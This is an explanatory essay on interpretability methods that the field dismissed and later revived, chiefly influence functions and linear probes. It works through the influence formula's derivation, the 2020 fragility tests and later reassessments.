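# Methods rehabilitated after being dismissed by the field

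## What counts as dismissing a method and as rehabilitating it

Researchers have many techniques for finding out why an AI system behaves as it does and for detecting when it behaves badly. Some of these techniques lose the field's confidence after a run of bad results and regain it a few years later, sometimes in much the same form.

Influence functions are one of two central cases. They estimate how a trained model would change if one of its training examples had counted for more or less. They began in statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that the estimates were often wrong for deep networks. Grosse and colleagues still applied the method to large language models in 2023.

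The other central case is the linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a labelled property (say, that a user is asking for something harmful) in the numbers a network computes internally. For a time, much of the field focused instead on sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of candidate concepts from those same numbers without any labels. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes were better than sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests, and the team gave its basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

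### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies and adds, and passes on a new list. The numbers that pass through the network while it processes an input are its activations. The multipliers are its parameters, which stay fixed after training.

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training data. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and a training step uses it to move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Test data are examples that the researchers kept out of training. They are out-of-distribution if they differ in kind from the training data, as when a probe is tested on harmful requests disguised with a trick that was absent from its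 training set.

A yardstick is the quantity researchers compare a method's output with when testing the method. A baseline is a simpler or established method that a new one should beat.

### Dismissal, rehabilitation and premature verdicts

A dismissal is a field's widely shared judgement that a method is not worth relying on, or not worth further work, for some purpose. One negative paper or one team's change of plan is not a dismissal. Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not think sparse autoencoders were useless and did not want everyone to stop working on them. The wider reaction was harsher, according to Christopher Potts of Stanford. In his 2026 annotations to *Methodological disaster zone*, his own comic song about the dispute, he calls the turn against sparse autoencoders "shockingly abrupt" and compares it to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that jigsaws are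 good only for curves. Potts is not a neutral observer, since he helped build a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did badly. But his comparison shows why the definition includes "for some purpose", since evidence against one use of a tool easily turns into a judgement on the whole tool.

A dismissed method is rehabilitated when researchers use or recommend it again, whether or not it has changed and whether or not they are right to do so. Influence functions meet this standard, since programmers now have libraries such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) for tracing the behaviour of large language models to their training data. Probes meet it too, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) makes a strong claim for them in its title. But a method in use can still be in doubt. In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues found in *Under the Influence* that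 the training examples with the highest influence scores are relevant on average but do not always contain the property they should explain.

A verdict is premature if it goes further than the evidence available at the time, even if it later proves right. A verdict that the evidence supported can still turn out to be wrong, but that does not make it premature. Favourable verdicts can be premature too. In August 2024, Potts complained that the field was converging on sparse autoencoders without a record of successes to justify it.

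One verdict from the long neglect of neural networks was premature and wrong. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks with a single layer of adjustable parameters. They proved that such networks have severe limits. They had no theorem about networks with more layers, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" (quoted in Olazaran (1991), *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). Networks with many layers now underlie almost all of AI. Minsky and Papert did label the judgement as intuition and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important problem. Their readers were less careful, and Papert (1988) complained in *One AI or Many?* that people took the book as proof that the whole approach was dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this".

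A verdict can also be justified by the evidence available at the time and still be wrong. Through the 1990s and 2000s, most computer-vision researchers expected little of neural networks. Jitendra Malik, one of the sceptics, recalled in Communications of the ACM that the few remaining enthusiasts had little success on the benchmark problems the field cared about. He told Geoffrey Hinton that only results on real-world datasets would convince anybody. In 2012 Hinton and two students produced such results when they won the ImageNet contest in identifying objects in photographs by a wide margin. The sceptics had misjudged what bigger networks with more data could do.

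Cold fusion is a plausible case of a dismissal that was premature but right, though not a clear-cut one. After the effect was announced in 1989, other laboratories failed to reproduce it and the subject became almost untouchable. Three decades later, a team funded by Google suspected that this judgement "might have been premature" and ran new experiments at several institutions. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reports that they found no evidence of the effect. If the team's suspicion was sound, the field had reached the right conclusion too soon. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, Ball judges that later work by the same team bore out its hope of finding new science in how hydrogen behaves inside palladium. The conclusion that the effect does not exist has therefore held up better than the idea that there was nothing to study.

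Papert supplies a cleaner instance. He and Minsky knew perceptrons extremely well, yet it sometimes took them years to prove one of their conjectures, or to discover that it was seriously flawed. Had they announced the sound ones as findings before they had the proofs, they would have been premature and right. (The remaining combination, warranted and right, is ordinary science and needs no example.)

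### Three grounds for dismissal

Sometimes a field drops a method because somebody has refuted a claim made for it. The perceptron's simplest limit shows what a refutation looks like. A unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. No choice of weights or threshold makes it output 1 exactly when the inputs differ. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would require *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*, and (0, 0) would require *t* ≥ 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so the unit would also output 1 for (1, 1), where it should output 0.

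A one-layer network cannot compute exclusive-or, but adding an intermediate unit makes it possible. The unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and it then subtracts 2 from the sum. With both input weights at 1 and the threshold at 0.5, the network gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. A refutation of this kind is permanent but narrow, because it does not apply to networks with an added layer.

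Unreliable results are a different ground, and the one on which Basu and colleagues called influence functions fragile. Nobody had shown that the method could not work. It worked in some networks and failed in others. Their yardstick was retraining, which means altering the training set, training again and looking at what happened. Their main measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the sizes of the numbers. Suppose a method scores four training examples 9, 5, 2 and 1, while retraining finds effects of 30, 4, 6 and 1. The method's ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the true ranking is 1, 3, 2, 4. The differences in rank are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. For *n* items without ties the formula is

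1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

which here gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated orderings give values around 0. The measure suits influence functions because their users mostly want to know which examples matter most. A low correlation, however, can come from a bad method or from a bad yardstick, and the number alone does not tell the two apart.

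The remaining ground for dismissing a method is that a simpler baseline did better. Researchers often make this comparison using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if a detector gives two harmful requests scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks the harmful request higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 0.75.

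Linear probes in *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reached a mean AUROC of 0.9999 on artificial activations with known features. They scored 0.974 on another accuracy measure, compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. The probes were expected to win because they learned from labels, which the autoencoders didn't have. This illustrates a general problem with dismissing a method because it lost to a baseline. The method can lose while doing what its designers built it to do, and it can later win without having improved if the task is different or the competition is weaker. Neural networks lost favour because of such comparisons. In an interview excerpted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Hinton said that in the 1990s other methods that were easier for a novice "did as well or better" on many problems.

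### Three routes back

Researchers may rehabilitate a dismissed method because they find a fault in the test used to dismiss it. The measure it was compared against may have been noisy, or may have been a quantity the method never estimated. Basu and colleagues raised the first concern about their own work, finding that on ImageNet even the effects obtained by retraining could be inaccurate and noisy.

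A method can also be rehabilitated because it has changed. Multilayer networks became usable once researchers had backpropagation, a procedure for computing the gradient through all the layers. The 2012 revival is harder to classify. According to Malik, the main design features dated from the 1980s, and much of the credit belongs to large labelled datasets and graphics chips. It still seems best to count this as a changed method, because nobody in 1990 could have built and tested a network that large, so no judgment made then was based on testing one.

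A method can also be rehabilitated without changing, when people use it for a different purpose. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that sparse autoencoders may be weak at acting on known concepts but strong at discovering unknown ones. A physics paper, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), makes a similar distinction. Its linear probe predicted one kind of measurement error with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single dictionary item passed the validation criteria for that task. The paper nevertheless treats the two tools as having slightly different uses: the probe for measuring how well one can predict a known concept, and the dictionary for finding separate features that one can interpret and test.

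Rehabilitating a method shows that the original verdict was mistaken only if the test behind it was faulty. In that case, the evidence never supported the verdict, though the method may still be poor, and a sound test has to settle that. If the method has changed, the verdict may still be true of the old version. If the method is now used for a new purpose, the verdict still holds for the old one.

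"Not worth further work" is partly a forecast, and a later success with a changed method refutes a forecast. Minsky and Papert's guess about multilayer networks was refuted this way, but every theorem in their book still holds. Findings and forecasts therefore need separate treatment, even when a single sentence contains both.

### Four questions for every case

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) recommends judging individual claims instead of dismissing whole areas, having watched neural networks, language generation and reinforcement learning each go from unfashionable to dominant. Four questions make this practical: what the critics tested, what standard they used, what changed before the revival, and which part of the criticism still stands.

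The 1969 critics of neural networks had tested networks with one adjustable layer, and the evidence about deeper ones was weaker. Olazaran's interviews show that a group at the Stanford Research Institute had moved on to other work by about 1966, partly because it could not find a way to train more than one layer. Several years of failure by capable people is a reason for pessimism, but it is far from proof that no way exists.

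The perceptron was judged on a set of visual puzzles, such as telling whether the number of dark squares on a grid is odd or even. David Block, a colleague of the perceptron's inventor Frank Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, so this failure matters little for a machine meant to approximate human perception. Olazaran takes such exchanges as a sign that technical superiority itself depends on how a controversy ends. This claim fits the step from the theorems to the dismissal rather well, but it goes too far if applied to the theorems themselves, which hold whoever wins the argument.

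*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) says backpropagation was invented in 1963 and reinvented in 1976 and 1988, and attributes much of the delay to computers ill-suited to the arithmetic that deep networks need. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to classify cats. A year later another team did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips. The results changed minds where argument had not. Yann LeCun says in *Neural Net Worth*, published in Communications of the ACM, that "what people were convinced by were not theorems".

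The theorems about one-layer networks still hold, and so does a complaint Papert made in 1988, early in the revival. A network with the extra unit could finally learn to tell whether two inputs differ, but it took 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle to learn this rule, which has only four cases. Later researchers met the need for so many examples mostly by using far larger datasets and faster chips.

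## Influence functions and the tests that called them fragile

The direct way to learn how one training example affected a model is to remove the example, train again and compare the two models. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and doing it for every example in a dataset of 55,000 takes 55,000 more training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from the already trained model. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians mostly applied them to linear models and tiny datasets (24 data points and 10 parameters in one 1980 paper). *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) reduced the computation enough to make them practical for much larger models.

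### Deriving the formula

Write θ for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z. Training minimises the average loss over *n* examples:

R(θ) = (1/*n*) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)].

Let θ₀ be the parameters at the minimum. The gradient there is zero, so ∇R(θ₀) = 0.

Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves to a nearby point θ₀ + Δ, and the new gradient must be zero at that point:

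∇R(θ₀ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ₀ + Δ) = 0.

Because Δ is small, each gradient is roughly its value at θ₀ plus its rate of change times Δ. The rate of change of ∇R is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. This gives

∇R(θ₀) + HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ₀) + ε∇²L(z, θ₀)Δ ≈ 0.

The first term is zero. The last one multiplies two small quantities, ε and Δ, so it is much smaller than the others and drops out. What is left is

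Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀).

Dividing the change in the parameters by ε gives the influence of z on them, which is minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the loss on z. Every example starts with a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/*n*.

Users mostly care about a particular prediction, not about the parameters. By the chain rule, a small change in the parameters changes the loss on a test example by the gradient of that loss times the change. The influence of z on the test loss is therefore

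−∇L(z_test, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

A positive score means that extra weight on z raises the test loss, so z harms that prediction, and a negative score means that z helps (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). Some papers drop the minus sign so that the score describes the effect of removing z instead.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If moving the parameters in some direction would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, H is large in that direction, its inverse is small, and z can hardly move the model that way. Koh and Liang checked whether this term matters, using a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every 7 in the training set appeared to help the model recognise a certain 7 in the test set, although many of them actually made the model worse at recognising it.

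### A mean fitted to three numbers

We can try the formula by hand by fitting a single number θ to the data 1, 2 and 6, with the loss ½(*x* − θ)² for each data point *x*. The best fit is the mean, 3. The gradient of the loss on *x* is θ − *x*, which for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The second derivative is 1 for every data point, so H = 1. The influence of the 6 is then −1 × (−3) = 3. Removing the 6 means ε = −1/3, so the formula predicts that the fit falls by 1, from 3 to 2. It actually falls by 1.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

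The error comes from the term dropped in the derivation, not from the model. Removing the 6 also removes a third of the curvature. Restoring the term makes the curvature 1 + ε = 2/3 instead of 1, and the prediction becomes −1 ÷ 2/3 = −1.5, which is exactly right. For a mean of *n* numbers, the true change is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the predicted one, a factor of 1.5 for three numbers and about 1.00002 for 55,000.

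The formula also ranks the points correctly. It predicts that removing the 1 raises the fit by 2/3 and that removing the 2 raises it by 1/3, while the true changes are 1 and 1/2. Each prediction is two-thirds of the true change, so the rank correlation is perfect even though the predicted sizes are wrong.

Predicting a test loss adds another approximation, because it treats the loss curve as a straight line. For a test value of 5 and a fit of 3, the loss is 2. The gradient is 3 − 5 = −2, so a predicted fall of 1 in the fit should raise the loss by 2. The true fit of 1.5 gives a loss of 6.125, a rise of 4.125. The error from the straight-line approximation grows with the curvature and with the distance the parameters move.

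### What the formula assumes

The derivation set ∇R(θ₀) to zero, which is correct only if training has reached a minimum. It inverted H, which is possible only if no direction is flat. It also assumed that retraining would find the minimum next to θ₀, which a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) loss guarantees because it has only one minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies all these conditions.

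Deep networks usually satisfy none of them. Developers often stop training early, to save computing time or to keep the network from fitting noise in the data. The structure of a network also creates flat directions. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂. Doubling *w*₁ and halving *w*₂ leaves every output unchanged, so there is a curve of equally good solutions, and H has no inverse at any minimum on it. Larger networks also have many separate solutions, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. When training stops somewhere that is not a minimum, the loss may even curve downwards in some directions. In 2026 Sindlinger and colleagues still listed these violations as theoretical reasons why influence functions may not work well for language models.

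The usual repair is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001, its inverse is 1,000, and a modest gradient produces an enormous predicted change. Damping of 0.01 reduces the inverse to about 91. It also makes slightly negative curvatures positive. But the formula then describes a model held close to its current parameters, which isn't quite what leave-one-out retraining measures.

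Size is a further obstacle. A network with 25 million parameters has a Hessian with more than 600 trillion entries. Koh and Liang never wrote the matrix down. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector costs about as much as computing a gradient, and by repeating such multiplications they could approximate H⁻¹ times the test gradient. They needed to do this only once for each test example. After that, scoring a training example took one gradient and one multiplication. (Their approximation was still too slow for the largest models, which became feasible only with a different one, EK-FAC.)

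### The early success

For logistic regression on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the predicted and actual effects of removing an example matched closely. They then tried a convolutional network, the usual type for images, with only 2,616 parameters. They kept it that small, and used a tenth of the MNIST training set, because they had to retrain it over and over. After 500,000 steps it had not converged, and its Hessian had negative curvature, so they added damping of 0.01. They picked a test image that the network got wrong, removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn, and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. (Pearson's measure is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, so unlike Spearman's it depends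 on the sizes of the numbers.)

This was a surprisingly good result for a network that violated all of the method's assumptions. Koh and Liang also demonstrated practical uses for the method. In one demonstration, they trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing all but four of the children from the training data. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. Inspecting its parameters did not reveal why, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores ranked the four children highest, at 30 to 40 times the influence of the next patients. In another demonstration, the scores helped find deliberately mislabeled emails in a spam filter's training data.

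They also used influence functions to attack an image classifier. By changing a single training image too slightly for anyone to see, they could flip the classifier's answer on 335 of the 591 test images it had classified correctly.

Koh and Liang's hospital model and spam filter were logistic regressions. Their image classifier was a deep network with all but the last layer frozen, which they acknowledged is equivalent to logistic regression on fixed features. These applications are good evidence that influence functions are useful where the theory holds. For networks with several trained layers, the direct evidence that the estimates match retraining came from a network with 2,616 parameters, far smaller than the ones people wanted to explain.

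### The tests of 2020

Basu and colleagues tested which other networks the method worked for. To check its estimates, they followed Koh and Liang's procedure of removing one training example, continuing training from the parameters already found, and measuring the change in loss on a chosen test example. They continued training rather than restarting from random parameters to save computation, but they also compared the two approaches and reported that the parameters were close and the correlations similar.

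Their smallest experiment used Iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements, and a network small enough that they could compute its Hessian exactly. Any error therefore had to come from the influence formula or the retraining used to check it, not from approximating the Hessian. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the formula's predictions with the results of retraining for the most influential sixth of the training examples. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it.

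According to the derivation, weight decay should help because its penalty adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, which removes flat directions during training. When Basu and colleagues trained without the penalty, the Hessian had no inverse, so they had to add damping afterwards. The formula's predicted parameter changes were also much further from the actual changes after retraining than they were with the penalty.

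Network size also mattered, even on Iris. Widening a network from 8 units per layer to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, as the greatest curvature of the loss rose. The paper suggests that curvature was part of the reason, since a straight-line approximation is worse on a sharply curved surface. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the correlation fell as curvature rose.

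A convolutional network of about 2,600 parameters, trained on MNIST with weight decay, again gave good correlations for the most influential training images. The correlations were much weaker for training images with scores around the 30th percentile, and weaker in both groups without weight decay. For the most influential training images, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

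They then moved to larger networks, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each network they chose two test images, the one with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images. These are the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
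|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

LeNet is an early network, and this version has 44,000 parameters. The VGG and ResNet networks are far deeper, and ResNet50 was a standard choice for image recognition at the time.

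The choice of test image probably matters because the test gradient multiplies every influence score. When a network classifies an image correctly and confidently, that gradient is close to zero, removing any one training example changes almost nothing, and the ranking is mostly noise. High-loss images are more favourable to the method, and Koh and Liang had also used a misclassified image.

With 40 training images, two unrelated rankings would typically have a correlation within about 0.16 of zero, so the 0.22 for ResNet50 is hard to distinguish from chance, and the gap between 0.22 and 0.26 is not meaningful. The fall from 0.87 to 0.22 is much too large to come from chance differences in ranking. But each entry comes from a single test image, and correlations for the small network alone had varied by more than 0.5 between test images. The general decline across the columns is therefore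 more convincing than any single entry.

These tests would probably also have missed any highly influential image that received a low influence score, because Basu and colleagues used those scores to choose the training images for retraining.

For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, they trained a ResNet50, picked two test images at random and retrained the model without each of the 50 highest-scoring training images in turn. Both kinds of correlation were below 0.15 for both test images. The top-scoring photographs for a test image of a kit fox included sensible matches, such as a red wolf and a dingo, but also an iguana and an African elephant.

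### What Basu and colleagues conceded

Basu and colleagues were more careful in the paper than in its title. They acknowledged that influence functions often did respectably on CIFAR-10, with correlations above 0.6 for most of the networks on the highest-loss image. That is true of the Pearson correlations, which passed 0.6 for four of the five networks. The Spearman correlations, which they preferred, did so for only two. Still, a correlation of 0.63 for a VGG13 is hardly evidence of a broken method. Basu and colleagues suggested that influence functions did better on CIFAR-10 because the networks had less spare capacity there than on the easier MNIST digits, but admitted that the precise reasons were hard to establish.

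Weight decay helped less than the flower experiment suggested. On CIFAR-10, three of the deep networks did better without it on the highest-loss image, and the correlation for ResNet18 rose from 0.42 to 0.69. Basu and colleagues had used the same setting for every network and thought that each might need its own. In a separate experiment on a deeper network, when they increased weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.72. So some of the poor scores may reflect a badly chosen setting. That is still a problem for anyone who wants to explain a model somebody else has trained, because they cannot choose the setting.

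The ImageNet result has a more serious weakness. Basu and colleagues asked whether removing one photograph out of 1.2 million could noticeably change a model. They continued training on all the photographs for two passes over the data, the same number they had used for retraining. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. They concluded that this drift can obscure the effect of removing a single photograph, and proposed removing groups of examples instead to get a reliable benchmark.

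With a reference measurement that noisy, even a perfect estimator could score close to zero. The ImageNet correlations are therefore almost no evidence for or against influence functions. Yet the paper's conclusion counts them among its findings and calls the estimates at this scale "highly imprecise", the one place where it goes further than its evidence.

The rest of the paper supports "fragile" in the ordinary sense of the word. The method scores 0.97 or 0.508 on the same small dataset depending on a training penalty, so nobody should trust it without checking. But the paper does not support the view that influence functions inherently fail in neural networks, and it calls for better estimators without ever recommending that researchers give the method up.

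### How later papers cited the result

Some later papers repeated the finding along with its limits. According to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025), Basu and colleagues showed that influence functions in deep networks are sensitive to training settings and to the choice of Hessian approximation. Zhu and Cangelosi mention "discrepancies" with exact retraining. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a competing method, cites the 2020 paper among others to support the claim that such approximations "can be unreliable" when the loss is not convex. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024), Matelsky, Ungar and Kording wrote that the estimates "may grow fragile for sufficiently deep models". Instead of using the formula, they trained a language model further on one example at a time and measured what changed.

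Other retellings left out the qualifications. Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, a page written for a university course, told students that Basu and colleagues had found influence functions to be "not effective estimators for neural networks", although small neural networks had given correlations above 0.8. The page adds that the method has been useful for other purposes. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IMU*, a paper on making models forget chosen training data, summarise the 2020 conclusion as "often brittle and unreliable" and do not mention the good results on CIFAR-10. In 2025, *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* treated the method's unreliability in deep networks as background knowledge.

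The word "fragile" had also been used earlier in a different sense, which made confusion easy. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered test photographs of roses and sunflowers too slightly for anyone to see. The classifier's answer stayed the same, but on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five. The experiment did not compare influence scores with retraining. It used a network with only the last layer trained, a setting where the influence formula is well justified, and Ghorbani and colleagues stressed that their results did not mean that interpretation methods were broken. A method can correctly show that a network responds very differently to two nearly identical images.

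Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, nevertheless cite both papers together as demonstrations of fragility. They also give the best evidence that the field had dismissed influence functions, writing that the idea that these are inherently fragile in neural networks "is often believed". They were arguing against this idea, so they had some reason to make it sound widespread. But Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, also treated the fragility as already shown and asked only what caused it.

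The dismissal applied only to using influence functions to predict what leave-one-out retraining would do to a deep network, and research on them continued. Fan and colleagues, who had called the estimates brittle, built their own method on influence functions but restricted the calculation to the last layer, where the loss is convex. In 2023 Grosse, Bae and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Papers like these are a biased sample, because a researcher who read the 2020 results and chose another tool would have had no reason to write about it.

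Many researchers who kept working on influence functions stopped comparing their scores with retraining. They tested instead whether the scores could find training examples with deliberately wrong labels, as Koh and Liang had done with spam. Finding such examples is useful, but Bae and colleagues pointed out that this test provides no correct scores to compare against. Researchers therefore can't use it to tell whether improving one part of the calculation has made the scores more accurate.

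## Whether the fragility tests measured the right thing

Noisy retraining, as in the 2020 ImageNet test, can make even a perfect method appear to fail. If the noise in each run is *k* times as large as the real differences between examples, perfect predictions are expected to correlate with the results at about 1/√(1 + *k*²), which is 0.10 when *k* = 10. Averaging 100 runs for each removed example cuts the noise by a factor of 10 and raises the correlation to 0.71. Averaging 400 runs raises it to 0.89.

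A yardstick can also measure a different quantity from the one the method estimates. Averaging doesn't help then, because the yardstick and the method would disagree even without noise.

### Repeating the flower experiment

Epifano and colleagues returned to the small Iris networks and varied the width of a single hidden layer, then the number of five-unit layers. They repeated every experiment 50 times from different random starting points. Neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on the Spearman correlation. Basu and colleagues had found that both lowered it, but Epifano and colleagues say Basu's group reported no statistical tests, so chance differences between starting points may explain some of the decline.

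The repetition also has a weakness. After removing a flower, Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer and calculated influence for that layer alone. This again amounts to logistic regression, so the formula should work however deep the network is. Their null result is therefore weak evidence about networks in which every layer is retrained.

Tests on larger networks gave much the same result as in 2020. They used a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10 runs of each experiment. Only the small network on MNIST gave a significant correlation, and performance fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. Bayesian networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each parameter, had done best on Iris but had no advantage here.

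Epifano and colleagues nevertheless blamed the test. They tracked the loss on the test example during retraining. On Iris the loss settled smoothly, but for a network with 128 units on MNIST it jumped sharply, which they took as a sign that the network had left its original minimum. If so, retraining compares two separate solutions, while the influence formula describes a small shift within one. Training steps that are too large could also cause the jumps, so they are not conclusive. Either way, the measured change reflects more than the removal of one image.

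They also criticised Spearman's correlation, with less success. They showed two cases that both scored 0.85, but the predicted effects matched the true ones (apart from scale) in only one. This is a good reason to distrust a high score, but it doesn't explain why deep networks get low ones.

They concluded that there was no evidence that the explanations were inaccurate, but admitted that they had not found out where or why the testing procedure fails. Their results on larger networks are consistent with a failure of either the method or the test.

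### What the damped formula approximates

In practice, researchers add damping to the influence formula, and many replace the Hessian with a related matrix called the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Bae and colleagues reached a more specific diagnosis by asking what change in a model this altered formula describes. They called the answer the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF.

Start with the trained model as it stands, finished or not. Give one example z a little more or less weight and let the parameters adjust, but penalise the model for changing its outputs on the training data and for moving its parameters. The PBRF gives the resulting parameters for each extra weight ε. They are the θ that minimises

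(1/*n*) × [D₁(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ)] + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

Here θₛ stands for the current parameters and λ is the damping constant. Each D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on one training example has moved. If ℓ is the loss as a function of the output, yₛ the old output and y the new one, then

D = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yₛ) − ∇ℓ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ).

D is the amount by which the loss at y exceeds a straight-line prediction made from the model's earlier output, yₛ. For the squared loss ½(y − t)², where t is the correct answer, D is ½(y − yₛ)², which does not depend on t. D therefore penalizes any move away from the earlier output, even a move toward the correct answer. For example, if the correct answer is 6 and the earlier output is 4, moving the output to 5 lowers the ordinary loss from 2 to 0.5 but raises D from 0 to 0.5.

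When ε is zero, θₛ minimises the whole expression, because both penalties are zero there and cannot be negative. This is true even if training stopped early. For a small ε, we can repeat the derivation of the original influence formula. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum, and the curvature of the first term at θₛ is

G = (1/*n*) × [J₁ᵀH₁J₁ + … + JₙᵀHₙJₙ],

where each J describes how the outputs on one example change with the parameters, and each H is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The ordinary Hessian has a further part that comes from the curvature of the network itself, multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the Bregman divergence that gradient is zero at θₛ, so the extra part drops out. The parameter penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, which gives

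(G + λI)Δ + ε∇L(z, θₛ) ≈ 0,

Δ ≈ −ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θₛ).

This is the damped influence estimate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) go through the same derivation in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and show that the estimate is exactly the derivative of the PBRF at ε = 0. The inverse always exists because the usual losses are bowl-shaped as functions of the outputs, so G never curves downwards.

Leave-one-out retraining uses the actual training loss R instead of the penalty on changed outputs. If training stopped early, the gradient of R at θₛ is not zero, and this gradient adds a change that does not shrink with ε. Suppose a model fits a single number to 60,000 data points with a mean of 3, and training stops at 2.9. Removing a data point of 6 and retraining to convergence raises the fit by almost 0.1, to about 2.99995, although the removal lowers the mean by 0.00005.

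In this example the rise is almost the same whichever point we remove, so it would not change the ranking of the points. In a neural network, the result of further training also depends on how the data are shuffled and which solution the network approaches. This variation can easily hide the effect of one example.

### Five sources of disagreement

To find out how much each approximation matters, Bae and colleagues built a chain of models from full retraining to the influence estimate, changing one thing at a time:

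- The **warm-start gap** is the difference between retraining from the original starting point and continuing from the trained parameters.
- The **proximity gap** comes from adding the penalty on moving the parameters, which corresponds to damping.
- The **non-convergence gap** comes from replacing the training loss with the penalty on changed outputs, which removes the effect of training for longer.
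- **Linearisation error** comes from replacing the network and its loss with simpler local approximations.
- **Solver error** comes from calculating the inverse only approximately.

They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured the average distance between the outputs of neighbouring models in the chain. These are some of the results:

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
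|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
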